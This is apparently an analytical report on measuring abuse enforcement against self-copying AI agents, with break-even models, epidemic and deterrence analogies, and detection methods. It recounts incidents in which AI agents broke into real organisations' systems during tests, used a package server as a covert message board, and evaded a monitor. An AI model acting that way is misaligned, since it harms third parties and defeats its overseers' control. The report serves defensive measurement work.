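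Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) can't show what led to the bans either. It covers only May to December 2025 and the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the act. Anthropic also says that the official templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai, which is fair, since lawmakers wrote the act mainly for websites and social media.

### What 832 selected accounts can show

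In June 2026, Anthropic published a much more detailed account of a tiny part of its enforcement, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each user's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

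The 832 accounts were only some of those Anthropic had investigated and banned for this kind of activity. The researchers picked them because there was enough detail to identify the techniques, so the number doesn't measure how common such users are. One of the study's main findings is that a growing number of people use AI for cyber operations, but a change in the mix of a selected sample can't establish that.

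The study is better evidence that the cases became more serious, but Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed. Investigators might also have found more to score because they wrote fuller reports. There is some evidence against this, because the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and fuller reports should have raised that median. The researchers also use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although one person can have several accounts.

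Of the 832, 54 used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network (lateral movement), which is relevant to concerns about self-copying agents. This group had the highest average risk, at 56.4 compared with 46.8 overall. No change in it would be visible in the company's half-yearly totals, because a figure of 11.4 million could be off by up to 50,000 from rounding, which is 60 times the size of the whole study. Staff time could therefore have limited the bans that need skilled investigators throughout, however the total changed.

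### A proposal to share reports of rogue agents

Takedown reports describe what one provider removed. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed instead collecting reports from many companies on what AI agents did. Nvidia had announced the alliance in July, days after the Hugging Face break-in. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

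The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the draft on 4 August. Companies would send confidential reports of security incidents and near misses involving AI to a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would look for recurring failures and publish advice. SAFE is modeled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft rules. Members would report any case in which an AI system got into someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it shouldn't. This would apply even if everyone involved believed the target was a simulation. Members would also keep the agent's prompts, actions and credentials as evidence. They would send SAFE a first report within four business days, publish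 a preliminary report within 30 days where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the 30-day deadline would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", so a company could have grounds to publish late or leave things out.

These rules would fix some of the problems with takedown counts. They define what a company has to report, and they cover near misses, which no removal count includes. Cloud providers could report agents they found on customers' machines, so the exchange might receive reports of agents whose owners would never come forward.

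But the four-day reporting period can't start until somebody notices the incident. If a saturated team hadn't opened the alert, it would have nothing to report, and that month would look the same as one without incidents. The number of reports would also depend on how many companies took part and how conscientious they were, so a rise could just mean that more companies had joined.

Participation may be the biggest weakness. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members, although agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused the incidents that prompted the proposal. Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy said hundreds of companies were waiting for approval, but conceded some would ask whether sharing was in their interest. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*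 lists SAFE as a request for comments, so it isn't yet a working system.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents a related project, FLARE-AI, which addresses the problem of reports reaching too few companies. It sends a single report of a flaw to every organisation that needs it, though only a few had agreed to receive these reports at launch. If FLARE-AI were widely adopted, one flaw could be counted in a dozen companies' figures, and anyone adding them up would need to remove the duplicates.

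### Why providers publish so little

Providers have some good reasons to limit disclosure. Offenders could use a published alert threshold to stay below it, and a published three-week queue to judge how long they had before the provider acted. Details about small categories can also expose individuals. Worldstream received only three notices about the unauthorised publication of personal data in 2025, and much more detail about any of them might identify the victim.

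Companies also have to think about lawsuits and bad publicity. Axios points out that SAFE offers no formal legal protection to a company that volunteers damaging facts about itself. A host that disclosed a backlog of 30,000 unread complaints would likewise be giving evidence to anyone whose complaint was among them.

These are not very strong arguments against publishing a yearly backlog figure. By the time a report comes out in February, the figure for 31 December is two months old and of little use to an attacker, who could learn more by opening an account and seeing how long it lasts. Publishing the figure would also take almost no work. Worldstream's ticketing software already records each notice with its deadlines and outcome, and other sizeable hosts presumably have something similar. Hosts seem more likely to leave the figure out because of embarrassment and legal risk.

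Prevalence is different because measuring it takes so much work. Some social media companies estimate it by checking random samples of what users see, which is practical because most posts take seconds to judge. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a cloud provider's workloads breaks the rules. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten offenders, and investigating the whole sample at 1.5 hours per workload would occupy all ten analysts for 50 weeks. Quicker checks would tend to miss the quiet workloads that the provider most needs to find. The analysts would also have to investigate about 9,990 customers who had done nothing wrong, and a host like Worldstream, which has no routine access to what its customers store, would have to obtain that access first.

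## When growth outruns removals

Most of the calculations so far assumed that enforcement doesn't affect the number of offenders, so a saturated team could misjudge the problem but not make it worse. When workloads copy themselves, a saturated team can also make the problem worse, because the copies it misses this week add to next week's population. The same 200 removals are then a smaller share of the total.

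### The break-even population

Let N be the number of offending workloads, r the weekly rate at which each one makes new copies, and C the largest number the team can remove in a week. While the team works at its limit,

dN/dt = rN − C

The population changes by the number of new copies minus the number of removals. The two are equal at the break-even population, N = C/r, where C is the number of removals per week and r is the weekly growth rate without removals. If copies would double every four weeks without removals, r is ln 2 ÷ 4, or about 0.173. A team that removes 200 workloads a week then breaks even at about 1,154 workloads.

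The equation has an exact solution:

N(t) = C/r + (N(0) − C/r) × e^(rt)

The distance from break-even therefore doubles every four weeks, whichever side the population starts on. Here are two populations that start fairly close together.

| Week | Population starting at 1,000 | Removals that week | Population starting at 1,300 | Removals that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,300 | 200 |
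| 4 | 846 | 200 | 1,446 | 200 |
| 8 | 538 | 200 | 1,738 | 200 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 2,321 | 200 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 3,488 | 200 |

The two teams report the same number of removals each week for more than eleven weeks. Then the first team runs out of offenders, so it finishes the 13-week quarter with about 2,320 removals, while the second finishes with 2,600. A reader who measured effort by removals would probably prefer the second team, even though it is falling behind.

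The larger population also looks harmless at first. It grows by 11% in the first four weeks, then by 20%, 34% and 50% in the next three four-week periods. Net growth per workload is r − C/N, which rises towards r as the fixed number of removals is spread over more workloads. The population therefore grows faster than exponentially, even though each copy reproduces at a constant rate. Projecting the first 11% forward gives about 1,990 workloads in week 16, but the population reaches 3,488.

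For the same reason, the longer the hypothetical team waits to add analysts, the more it needs. Each analyst completes 20 investigations a week. Two extra analysts at the start would have been enough to make the population of 1,300 shrink. By week 8 the team would need six extra analysts, and by week 16 it would need 21.

The break-even population is about 1.44 times the number of removals a team can make in one doubling time, so it halves if copying becomes twice as fast.

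| Doubling time without removals | 100 removals a week | 200 removals a week | 400 removals a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 21 | 41 | 82 |
| 1 week | 144 | 289 | 577 |
| 4 weeks | 577 | 1,154 | 2,308 |
| 26 weeks | 3,751 | 7,502 | 15,004 |

All of these figures assume that every investigation finds an offender and removes exactly one workload. False alarms lower the break-even point substantially. Suppose the earlier random-order team gets 800 false alarms a week and each offending workload raises one alert a week. Removals are then 200 × N/(N + 800), which exceeds new copies only while N is below 200/r − 800, or 354. If copies double in less than about 2.8 weeks, there is no break-even point, and the team can't shrink even a tiny population.

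The equation also leaves out copies that arrive from outside. If 50 a week come in from other companies' machines, a quarter of the team's work goes to offsetting them, and the break-even population drops from 1,154 to 866.

### Epidemics that outgrow their testing

Models of epidemics with limited testing have a similar structure, and some researchers have worked out their behaviour in detail. In the quarantine model by Börner and colleagues, the infected share of the population, i, changes according to

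di/dt = βsi − γi − min(δi, κ/N)

Here N is the number of people and s is the share still susceptible. The terms are new infections, recoveries, and removals into quarantine, which are capped at κ. Early in an outbreak s is close to 1, so β − γ corresponds to r. Once quarantine is full, the equation has the same form as rN − C.

Suppose that, before quarantine fills up, the abuse team removes offenders at a rate of 0.5 per workload per week. It reaches its limit of 200 removals a week at 400 workloads, but the population grows only above 1,154. Between those two numbers, the team is saturated but the population is still shrinking. A population that started at 1,000 would fall to 400 after about nine weeks, and the removal count would then decline gradually instead of stopping abruptly. Conversely, if detection is so poor that the removal rate is below 0.173, the population grows even while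 analysts have time to spare.

Börner and colleagues also show that when capacity is fixed, an outbreak that should die out on average can still grow past the limit by chance, although the probability falls exponentially as capacity increases. In the abuse example, if copying and removal both happen at random, chance matters mainly within about 34 workloads of break-even (the square root of 1,154). A population of 1,120 would have roughly a one in six chance of growing past the limit, while one of 1,000 would have almost none.

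Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2020), in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, simulated about ten million people on a grid instead of writing differential equations. Every day each infectious person may infect four neighbours and one person chosen at random. Half of those infected have weak symptoms that nobody notices. The others go straight into quarantine and get a test, and a positive result puts their neighbours in quarantine and in the queue for tests. Laboratories can do 1,000 tests a day. What happens depends on a simple difference:

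Δ = tests available − people suspected of infection

The researchers varied the basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and nobody intervenes. Without testing, outbreaks grow smoothly as R₀ rises above 1. With testing, the disease dies out if R₀ is below about 2.5. At that threshold, the share of people who eventually catch it jumps from almost nothing to about half.

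At an R₀ of 2.7, testing and tracing at first hold the number of new infections per case just above 1, so the outbreak grows slowly. When Δ eventually reaches zero, infected people wait for tests and have longer to infect others. This lengthens the queue and raises the number of infections per case again, so growth becomes faster than exponential. Scarselli and colleagues note that this acceleration would be hard to see in practice, because by then the tests no longer track the number of infections.

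The paper also simulates 30-day lockdowns that begin after 10,000 people are infectious. With an initial R₀ of 2, a lockdown that lowers R₀ by more than about 0.7 ends the outbreak. If the lockdown is slightly weaker, there are still more suspected cases than tests when it lifts, and the epidemic takes off again.

The same thing happens in the break-even equation. Suppose the provider of the larger population introduces strict limits on new accounts in week 8, when there are 1,738 workloads, and the doubling time rises from four weeks to eight. The break-even population rises to 2,308, so the number of workloads starts to fall with no additional removals. If the provider lifts the limits after eight weeks, 1,167 workloads remain, 13 more than the original break-even point, and growth resumes unless the team is lucky. If it waits nine weeks, 1,063 remain, and the team could remove the rest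 without the limits. The team would report 200 removals a week in both cases.

A harsher model comes from Lamata-Otín, Reyna-Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Collapse transition in epidemic spreading subject to detection with limited resources*. Its equation for the infected share is

di/dt = β(k − 1)si − (μ + g)i

where k is the number of contacts per person, μ the recovery rate and g the detection rate. Detected people go into isolation and stop infecting others. As long as the infected share stays below a threshold θ, detection runs at its normal rate g₀. Above the threshold,

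g = g₀ × e^(−λ × infected people above the threshold)

so detections fall instead of levelling off, as in a radiation counter that goes quiet in a strong field. One example has 700 people, a threshold of 7%, or 49 infected, a g₀ of 0.2 and a λ of 1. With 49 people infected, the system detects about ten per unit of time. With 52, it detects about one every two units. No real health service is likely to lose 95% of its detections because of three extra patients, so that example shows an extreme case. It does produce a striking record, though: detections peak, fall while infections soar, and peak again once the epidemic has passed its height.

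The model has two thresholds. Outbreaks become possible at R₀ = 1, where R₀ already includes the effect of normal detection, unlike in the grid simulation. Detection collapses at a higher value, when the epidemic's peak would exceed θ even with detection working normally. With nobody in lockdown, the capacity needed to prevent this is

θ = 1 − (1 + ln R₀) ÷ R₀

For a θ of 7%, detection collapses at an R₀ of about 1.54. Lamata-Otín and colleagues use an R₀ of 1.6 in their example, and detection collapses, but putting a tenth of the population in lockdown prevents this. To avoid collapse at an R₀ of 3, detection would have to keep working with 30% of the population infected at once. λ affects how abrupt the collapse is, but not where it happens. If λ is large, an epidemic just past the threshold can become as big as one with no detection.

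These results come from algebra and simulation, not from a recorded epidemic that jumped like this. The general mechanism is still quite robust. Scarselli and colleagues found the same jump when they replaced the grid with two other kinds of contact network. The simple workload equation requires only that growth be proportional to the population and that removals have a limit.

### Safety in numbers

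Criminologists describe a different kind of feedback, in which an overloaded enforcement system attracts people who would otherwise have obeyed the rules. Kleiman (1991), in *Modelling Drug Markets*, illustrates it with parking. Each day, 1,000 commuters choose between a private lot that charges $6 and free spaces meant for shoppers. Parking all day in a free space carries a $10 fine, but the only ticket-writer can write just 100 tickets a day. For 100 or more violators,

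expected fine = $10 × 100 ÷ number of violators

The ticket-writer issues 100 tickets a day whether there are 100 violators or 1,000. If all 1,000 commuters park illegally, each pays an average of $1 a day in fines and has no reason to change. If only a few do, each is certain to pay $10, so the private lot is cheaper. The average fine equals the price of the private lot at 167 violators. Below that number, people return to the lot, and above it, more people park illegally. The same commuters, fine and ticket-writer can therefore produce either near-perfect compliance or almost none.

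Kleiman called this enforcement swamping, a term he also used as the title of a 1993 article. He thought it helped explain why street drug dealers gather in the same places, because being the only dealer on a corner is far riskier than being one of twenty. He also applied the idea to timing, arguing that the large effort against cocaine in the late 1980s would have achieved much more if it had come earlier, before the trade had grown.

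The model by Bond and Hagerty produces the same two outcomes with only two potential offenders. An authority sees an imperfect signal of what each has done and can investigate only one, so it picks whoever looks worse. If both commit a serious crime, each has a 50% chance of being investigated. If only one does, that person's chance is higher, say 80%. With a penalty of 10, offending when the other person does is worthwhile if the crime is worth more than 5, but offending alone is worthwhile only if it is worth more than 8. If the crime is worth between 5 and 8, both people could obey the law or both could break it, and neither would gain by changing alone.

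They also find, less intuitively, that adding investigators may lead some moderate offenders to commit worse crimes. When signals are accurate, serious offenders are already likely to be investigated, so extra capacity mainly raises the risk for moderate ones. This narrows the difference in risk between the two, which gives moderate offenders less reason to avoid serious crime. The effect requires fairly specific conditions, including a lighter penalty for moderate crime, and extra capacity also makes complete compliance more likely. Better signals don't have this drawback when people settle on the lowest stable level of crime. If this carried over to abuse teams, it would favour spending on detection over analysts, but the model is purely theoretical.

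### Concentrating on a few offenders

A swamped system can recover if it gains enough capacity to push it past the tipping point. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, argue that making punishment more likely can reduce the amount of punishment an authority has to inflict, because fewer people offend. In the parking example, enough ticket-writers to cover every car would soon have almost nobody to ticket, and they would be needed only until the commuters had changed their habits.

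Concentrating enforcement can have the same effect without any extra capacity. Kleiman's blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authority can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of punishment, for an average penalty of $7.50. That is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it. Now the authority announces that if both offend, it will punish Al. Al obeys, because $10 is less than $15. Bob is then certain to be punished if he offends, so he obeys too, and the authority punishes nobody. In theory this works with a priority list of any length, because nobody wants to be the first offender on it.

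In the car park version in Kleiman's *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), the ticket-writer starts from the front instead of choosing cars at random, so drivers in the first 100 spaces get a ticket every time. Once they learn this and leave 20 of those spaces empty, the same 100 tickets reach back to space 120, and the area of certain punishment slowly spreads across the lot. Signs would speed this up, provided the threat is real. An authority that threatens the whole lot when it can ticket only a tenth of it risks not being believed next time.

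The theoretical case for concentrating enforcement is stronger than the evidence that it works on real offenders. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* names two programmes that Kleiman thinks show it is feasible, the HOPE probation scheme and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point, but gives no results for either. Programmes of this type also tend to change several things at once. The review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* describes strategies that may make punishment more certain, faster and more severe, while also warning offenders directly of the consequences. If crime fell after such a programme, it would be hard to tell how much of the fall was due to concentration.

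Offenders also may not weigh risks as carefully as Al and Bob do. Kleiman calculates that the average American burglary in 2001 earned the burglar $250 to $300 and led to 36 days behind bars, averaged over the many burglars who escaped punishment and the few who served long sentences. That is less than $10 per day in jail, which hardly anyone would accept, yet police recorded about 2.1 million burglaries that year. However, burglary had fallen by about half since 1975, while expected punishment had risen from 6 days to 36. Deterrence deserves only some of the credit, because the fall in burglaries itself helped raise the punishment per burglary, and burglars in prison can't break into houses.

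### From offenders to copies

The break-even calculation holds even if no one responds to risk, because a self-copying agent that ignores enforcement will still multiply if the team removes too few copies. Swamping depends on someone responding to risk, and for now that would have to be mainly the people who start or profit from such agents.

Suppose an operator spends $100 to set up a workload that earns $20 a week, at a provider that removes 200 offenders a week at random. With 400 offenders, a workload lasts two weeks on average and loses $60. With 2,000, it lasts ten weeks and makes $100. Above 1,000 offenders, the workload is profitable on average, so more operators join, adding to any copying the agents do themselves. Copies could also accumulate at saturated providers without anyone choosing to put them there, because copies that last longer have more time to reproduce.

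Announcing a priority list might not work well against such operators. In the parking example, the fine is larger than the parking fee. Otherwise nobody would pay to park, even with a ticket-writer at every space. After a takedown, an operator may need little more than another stolen card to start again, and the new account won't be near the top of any priority list.

Concentrating removals can still help for a reason unrelated to deterrence, if the team can tell which copies spread fastest. Suppose there are 500 copies that double every two weeks and 800 that double every eight. Together they initially produce 243 new copies a week, so a team that removes 200 a week at random loses ground, and the fast copies make up a growing share of the total. If the team instead directs all 200 weekly removals at the fast copies, it eliminates them in just under six weeks. By then there are about 1,320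 slow copies, well below their break-even population of 2,308, and the team can clear them in another ten weeks at the same removal rate. Concentrating on one region or customer group would not have this effect if copies spread at the same rate everywhere, because the total would still grow by rN − C.

Bulk removal could change the outcome much more. If each investigation removed five copies, the break-even population would be 5,771. If investigators could trace shared files or addresses, the number of copies removed per case might grow with the population. Removals would then keep pace with copying, and there would be no break-even point. With 200 investigations a week, each would need to remove only about one in every 1,154 existing copies to shrink a population of any size. That seems achievable for identical copies on one provider's machines, but much less so for varied copies or hijacked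 customer machines.

Agents also need suitable machines and perhaps money to rent them, so growth can't continue at the same rate forever. If only K machines can host a copy, a simple version of the equation is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − C

With four-week doubling and 200 removals a week, the team eventually removes every copy, whatever the starting population, if there are fewer than about 4,600 suitable machines. With 10,000 suitable machines, the break-even population rises from 1,154 to 1,331, so the population of 1,300 would now shrink. But a population that passed 1,331 would grow until it levelled off at about 8,670. With so few free machines left, new copies would appear only as fast as the team removed old ones. The team could report 200 removals a week for years while 87% of the suitable machines ran offending copies.

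The growth rate, r, is the hardest number to supply because no self-sustaining population has been documented outside tests, so no one has measured it. Palisade's demonstration suggests that doubling times of hours are possible against easy targets, while Anthropic's researchers expected a worm on consumer devices to need days per copy. If the population doubled daily, a team that removes 200 copies a week would break even at 41 copies, and the population might pass that point before the team had investigated the first alert. But most machines are harder targets, and owners would wipe some copies without an abuse team's help. If copies disappeared faster than they reproduced, r would be negative and the population would die out by itself.

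## How to tell a saturated team from a controlled problem

In the break-even example, a shrinking population and a growing one both produced 200 removals a week for more than eleven weeks. The provider's staff could have told them apart sooner by counting alerts. If each offending workload raised one alert a week, alerts about the shrinking population would have fallen from 1,000 a week to 538 by week 8, while alerts about the growing one would have risen from 1,300 to 1,738.

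Records like these are easy to collect because the team already produces them. But they come from the same detection software and analysts as the removal count, so they share some of its faults. Independent measurements take more work, but they can include offenders that the software never flagged.

### What the queue shows

If a saturated team keeps its unopened alerts, its backlog grows every week, while the queue of a team that is keeping up fluctuates around a fairly constant level. The trend matters more than the size, since a large provider might have 5,000 alerts waiting every Monday and clear them by Wednesday.

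The median age of the alerts still waiting also helps show whether a team is keeping up. The median for closed alerts can mislead, because it can stay at two days while most alerts never close. If the median waiting alert is a day old, the team is probably keeping up. If it's four months old, the team is either falling behind or fell behind earlier and never cleared the backlog. Comparing the number of alerts opened with the number received shows which, since a team that opens more than it receives is recovering.

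A manager can improve both figures by deleting old alerts. Deleting them doesn't change the share of alerts never opened, as long as the provider tracks each week's alerts as a group. If 850 alerts arrive in the first week of March and the team ever opens only 200 of them, the share is 76%, whether the other 650 wait, expire or get a new label. If the problem is under control, the share should be close to zero. A provider can still lower the share by raising the alert threshold, or by letting software close alerts and counting those as opened. Offenders that never triggered an alert don't affect any of these figures.

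A long queue may also contain almost nothing but alerts about innocent customers. The team can find out by opening a random sample. Suppose 33,800 alerts are waiting and analysts open 100 of them, which takes 150 hours, or half the team's week. If six turn out to be real, the backlog contains about 2,000 real alerts, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 750 to 4,250. Some of those alerts will concern the same offender, and some offenders will have left, but the manager still learns whether the backlog is mostly false alarms.

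### Hit rates at the bottom of the list

If a team always opened real alerts first and had more of them than it could handle, every investigation would confirm a violation. MIT IDSS's *Are the Coronavirus Case Counts Useful?* used this reasoning in 2020 to argue that testing limits weren't hiding the growth of the US epidemic. Even in New Jersey, the worst-affected state that week, only about 55% of tests were positive. The argument depends on good triage. An abuse team that opens alerts in random order can have a hit rate of 6% and still be badly saturated, so a low rate doesn't rule out saturation.

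A rising hit rate with a constant number of investigations usually means real offenders make up more of the queue. It can also mean that someone raised the alert threshold, or that analysts have started to favour cases that are quick to prove. Because the provider can change the rate so easily, a benchmark like the WHO's 5% for disease tests would not work here.

The hit rate among the lowest-ranked alerts a team opens is more useful than its overall hit rate. Suppose two teams each open 200 alerts a week and confirm 100. The first confirms 95 of its top 100 alerts and five of its bottom 100, while the second confirms 55 and 45. If both had time to open the next 100 alerts, the first team would probably find very few offenders, and the second might find around 40. So a team with an overall hit rate of 50% can have found nearly all the offenders it can detect, or it can simply lack the time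 to find more. This comparison works only if alerts are ranked by how likely they are to be real. A team that ranks by severity would have strong but minor cases throughout its list.

### How long offenders run before removal

When a problem is steady,

offenders running at a given time = offenders that start each week × average weeks each one lasts

If a team removes 200 offenders a week and each has been active for one week before removal, about 200 are active at any time. If each has been active for five weeks, about 1,000 are. A flat takedown count with lengthening times to removal is therefore a warning that the number of active offenders has grown. The provider should measure these times from when the activity starts, because measuring from the alert leaves out the time before detection.

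This measure can fail completely for self-copying agents. Suppose each copy makes new ones fast enough to double the population every four weeks if none were removed, and the team removes copies without regard to age. Then about half of the copies it removes will be less than four weeks old, whether the population is shrinking or growing rapidly, because new copies keep the population young. Dating the earliest copy in each family would be better, if investigators could trace the family.

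Long detection times can also have causes other than a full queue, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face noticed first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. OpenAI thus took about nine days from the start of the compromise to connect it with its own agents. The agents had gone from running code on a single part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than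 13 hours.

In OpenAI's account of the preceding weeks, staff opened alerts and misjudged them rather than leaving them in a queue. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders traced this to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using a software-package server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July another alert led responders to an administrator-level compromise of that server. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders handling the July response weren't aware of the message board. Axios also reported on these earlier signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

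More analysts might have helped a little, but the problem OpenAI describes is mostly one of understanding and communication. The case is evidence that detection can take much longer than an attack, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's team was saturated. The evidence also comes largely from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the week before OpenAI made the connection.

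### Adding investigators for two weeks

A provider can test for saturation by adding investigators and seeing whether removals rise. Suppose triage is perfect and the team of ten borrows five trained people for two weeks, which raises capacity from 200 investigations a week to 300. If there are 150 real alerts a week, removals stay at 150, because the team was already opening all of them. If there are 400, removals rise from 200 to 300.

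As with extra disease tests, a jump in this surge test shows that the team had been missing real offenders, but not that their number is growing. Repeating the test six months later may not show growth either. If real alerts doubled from 400 a week to 800, the perfect-triage team would remove 300 a week in both surges, because it would be saturated even with the borrowed staff. A better use of the extra people is to open a random sample of the alerts that the regular team leaves behind. The share that turn out to be real, multiplied by the number left behind, estimates how many real alerts the team is missing, and managers can compare that estimate between surges.

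When removals don't rise, the provider can't conclude that abuse is under control, because offenders that raise no alerts would stay hidden however many people it hired. Removals may also have stayed flat because the borrowed staff were slow or took up the regular analysts' time with questions. The provider should also count cases instead of accounts, because one large ring can make an ordinary fortnight look like a successful surge.

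If the agents copy themselves, the test may also change the outcome. Two weeks at 300 removals a week would cut the growing population from 1,300 to about 1,121, just under the break-even point of 1,154. With some luck, the original ten analysts could then remove the rest.

### Checking workloads at random

To find offenders that raise no alerts, someone has to investigate workloads chosen at random from everything the provider runs. If a share p of them break the rules, the chance that n random checks find none is

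(1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, this falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. A provider that finds no offenders in 3,000 checks can say with 95% confidence that prevalence is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of checks approximates this limit. But 0.1% of five million workloads is 5,000, more than four times the break-even population. To rule out a population above 1,154, the provider would need about 13,000 clean checks, which would take the team of ten 65 weeks.

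Random audits are also poor at detecting growth when offenders are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 3,000 checks find three offenders on average, or six if prevalence doubles. It wouldn't be unusual to find five the first time and four the second.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides an example of how much a sample can miss. The company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations after being told that it had no internet access. One incident consisted of four runs against the same organisation, so the three incidents involved six runs in all. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 12% chance of including any of the six. If each incident had been a single run, the chance would have been 6%. A 95% chance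 of including at least one of the six would have required a sample of about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total.

Waiting for complaints wouldn't have worked. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic searched the runs with software and identified three incidents by the following day, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic later reported that it found these in August, while assembling records for METR, and that they contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. A random sample of the original 141,006 would also have missed these transcripts, because an audit covers only the list it draws from. A cloud provider's list might leave out a region or the machines of a company it recently bought.

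The fourth incident also raised the longest known detection time from about three months to about seven, only because Anthropic had searched more thoroughly. A provider that published its longest detection time would have appeared to be getting worse at detection when it had improved.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, to Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar severity. This is far stronger evidence than a few thousand random checks, but it depends on how reliably the software recognises an incident. Even if the four known cases were typical, finding all four would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47%.

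There is some reason to worry that checks miss real cases. When Anthropic tried a new set of monitors on the three main incidents, the monitors would have missed the most troubling one, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the real internet as a simulation. Human auditors make mistakes too. If they recognise only half of the offenders they examine, 3,000 clean checks are consistent with a prevalence of 0.2%, or 10,000 workloads in five million.

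### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. A provider can do the same with two detection methods, say one that looks at network traffic and one that looks at payments. The formula for this method, called capture–recapture, is

estimated total = found by A × found by B ÷ found by both

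Suppose method A finds 200 offending workloads, method B finds 150, and 100 are on both lists. A found two thirds of the workloads on B's list. If A also found two thirds of all offenders, there are 300 in total, and the two methods together missed 50. If only 10 are on both lists, A found one in 15 of B's workloads. By the same reasoning, there are 3,000 offenders in total, and 2,660 are still undetected.

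Estimates from small overlaps are rough. Chance could easily have produced an overlap of 7 or 14 instead of 10, which would have made the estimate about 4,300 or 2,100. But even the lower estimate is about seven times 300.

The formula assumes being on one list makes a workload no more likely to be on the other. In practice, both methods tend to find the conspicuous offenders. Suppose there are 1,000 offending workloads, of which 200 are conspicuous and 800 are quiet. Each method finds 80% of the conspicuous ones and 5% of the quiet ones, so each finds 200 in total. About 130 will be on both lists, so the formula gives an estimate of 308 offending workloads. The two lists together contain about 270, so the provider would believe it had found nearly all of its offenders when it had missed almost three quarters of them.

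Dependence can also push the estimate up. If A mainly detects cryptocurrency miners and B mainly detects spam, their lists will barely overlap however well each one works. Overlap is also low if the team removes every workload as soon as A flags it, before B can check it. The provider can avoid this second problem by running both methods on the same day's records and comparing the lists before removing anything. For abuse, shared blind spots seem the more common problem, so it's safer to treat the result as a minimum. A third method would help show how strongly the other two depend on each other, though none of this can account for offenders that every method misses.

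The two lists can come from different companies, but then someone has to work out which entries match. OpenAI and Hugging Face did this in July by comparing credentials, a server name and an outside account that had turned up in both investigations. Each missed match makes the overlap too small and the estimate too large.

### Planted workloads and decoys

A provider can also run its own test by planting harmless workloads that imitate offenders, telling almost nobody, and recording what happens to them. Suppose it plants 100 in a quarter when it removes 360 real offenders. The figures below use the detection and investigation rates from two of the invented situations at the start of the report.

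| What happened to 100 planted workloads | Team out of hours | Offenders harder to see |
|---|---|---|
| Never flagged | 50 | 75 |
| Flagged but never opened | 30 | 5 |
| Opened and wrongly cleared | 2 | 2 |
| Removed | 18 | 18 |

In both columns the provider catches 18% of the planted workloads. If it catches real offenders at the same rate, 360 removals imply about 2,000 offenders, or between 1,300 and 3,300 allowing for sampling error. The rows above the total removed show what happened to the other 82 planted workloads, and therefore whether to hire analysts or improve the software. The test takes only 30 hours of analyst time, because analysts open just 20 of the planted workloads.

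Its main weakness is that people can only imitate offenders they already know about. If real offenders hide better than the imitations, the 18% is too high and the estimate of 2,000 is too low. A provider also couldn't safely release a self-copying agent on its own network, so it would have to plant an imitation that looks the same from outside but doesn't copy itself.

Replaying old incidents avoids some of the work. Anthropic tested several safeguards this way and found, for example, that those that block dangerous autonomous actions in Claude Code would have stopped two of its three main incidents. But old incidents are an easier test than new ones if engineers designed the safeguards with those incidents in mind.

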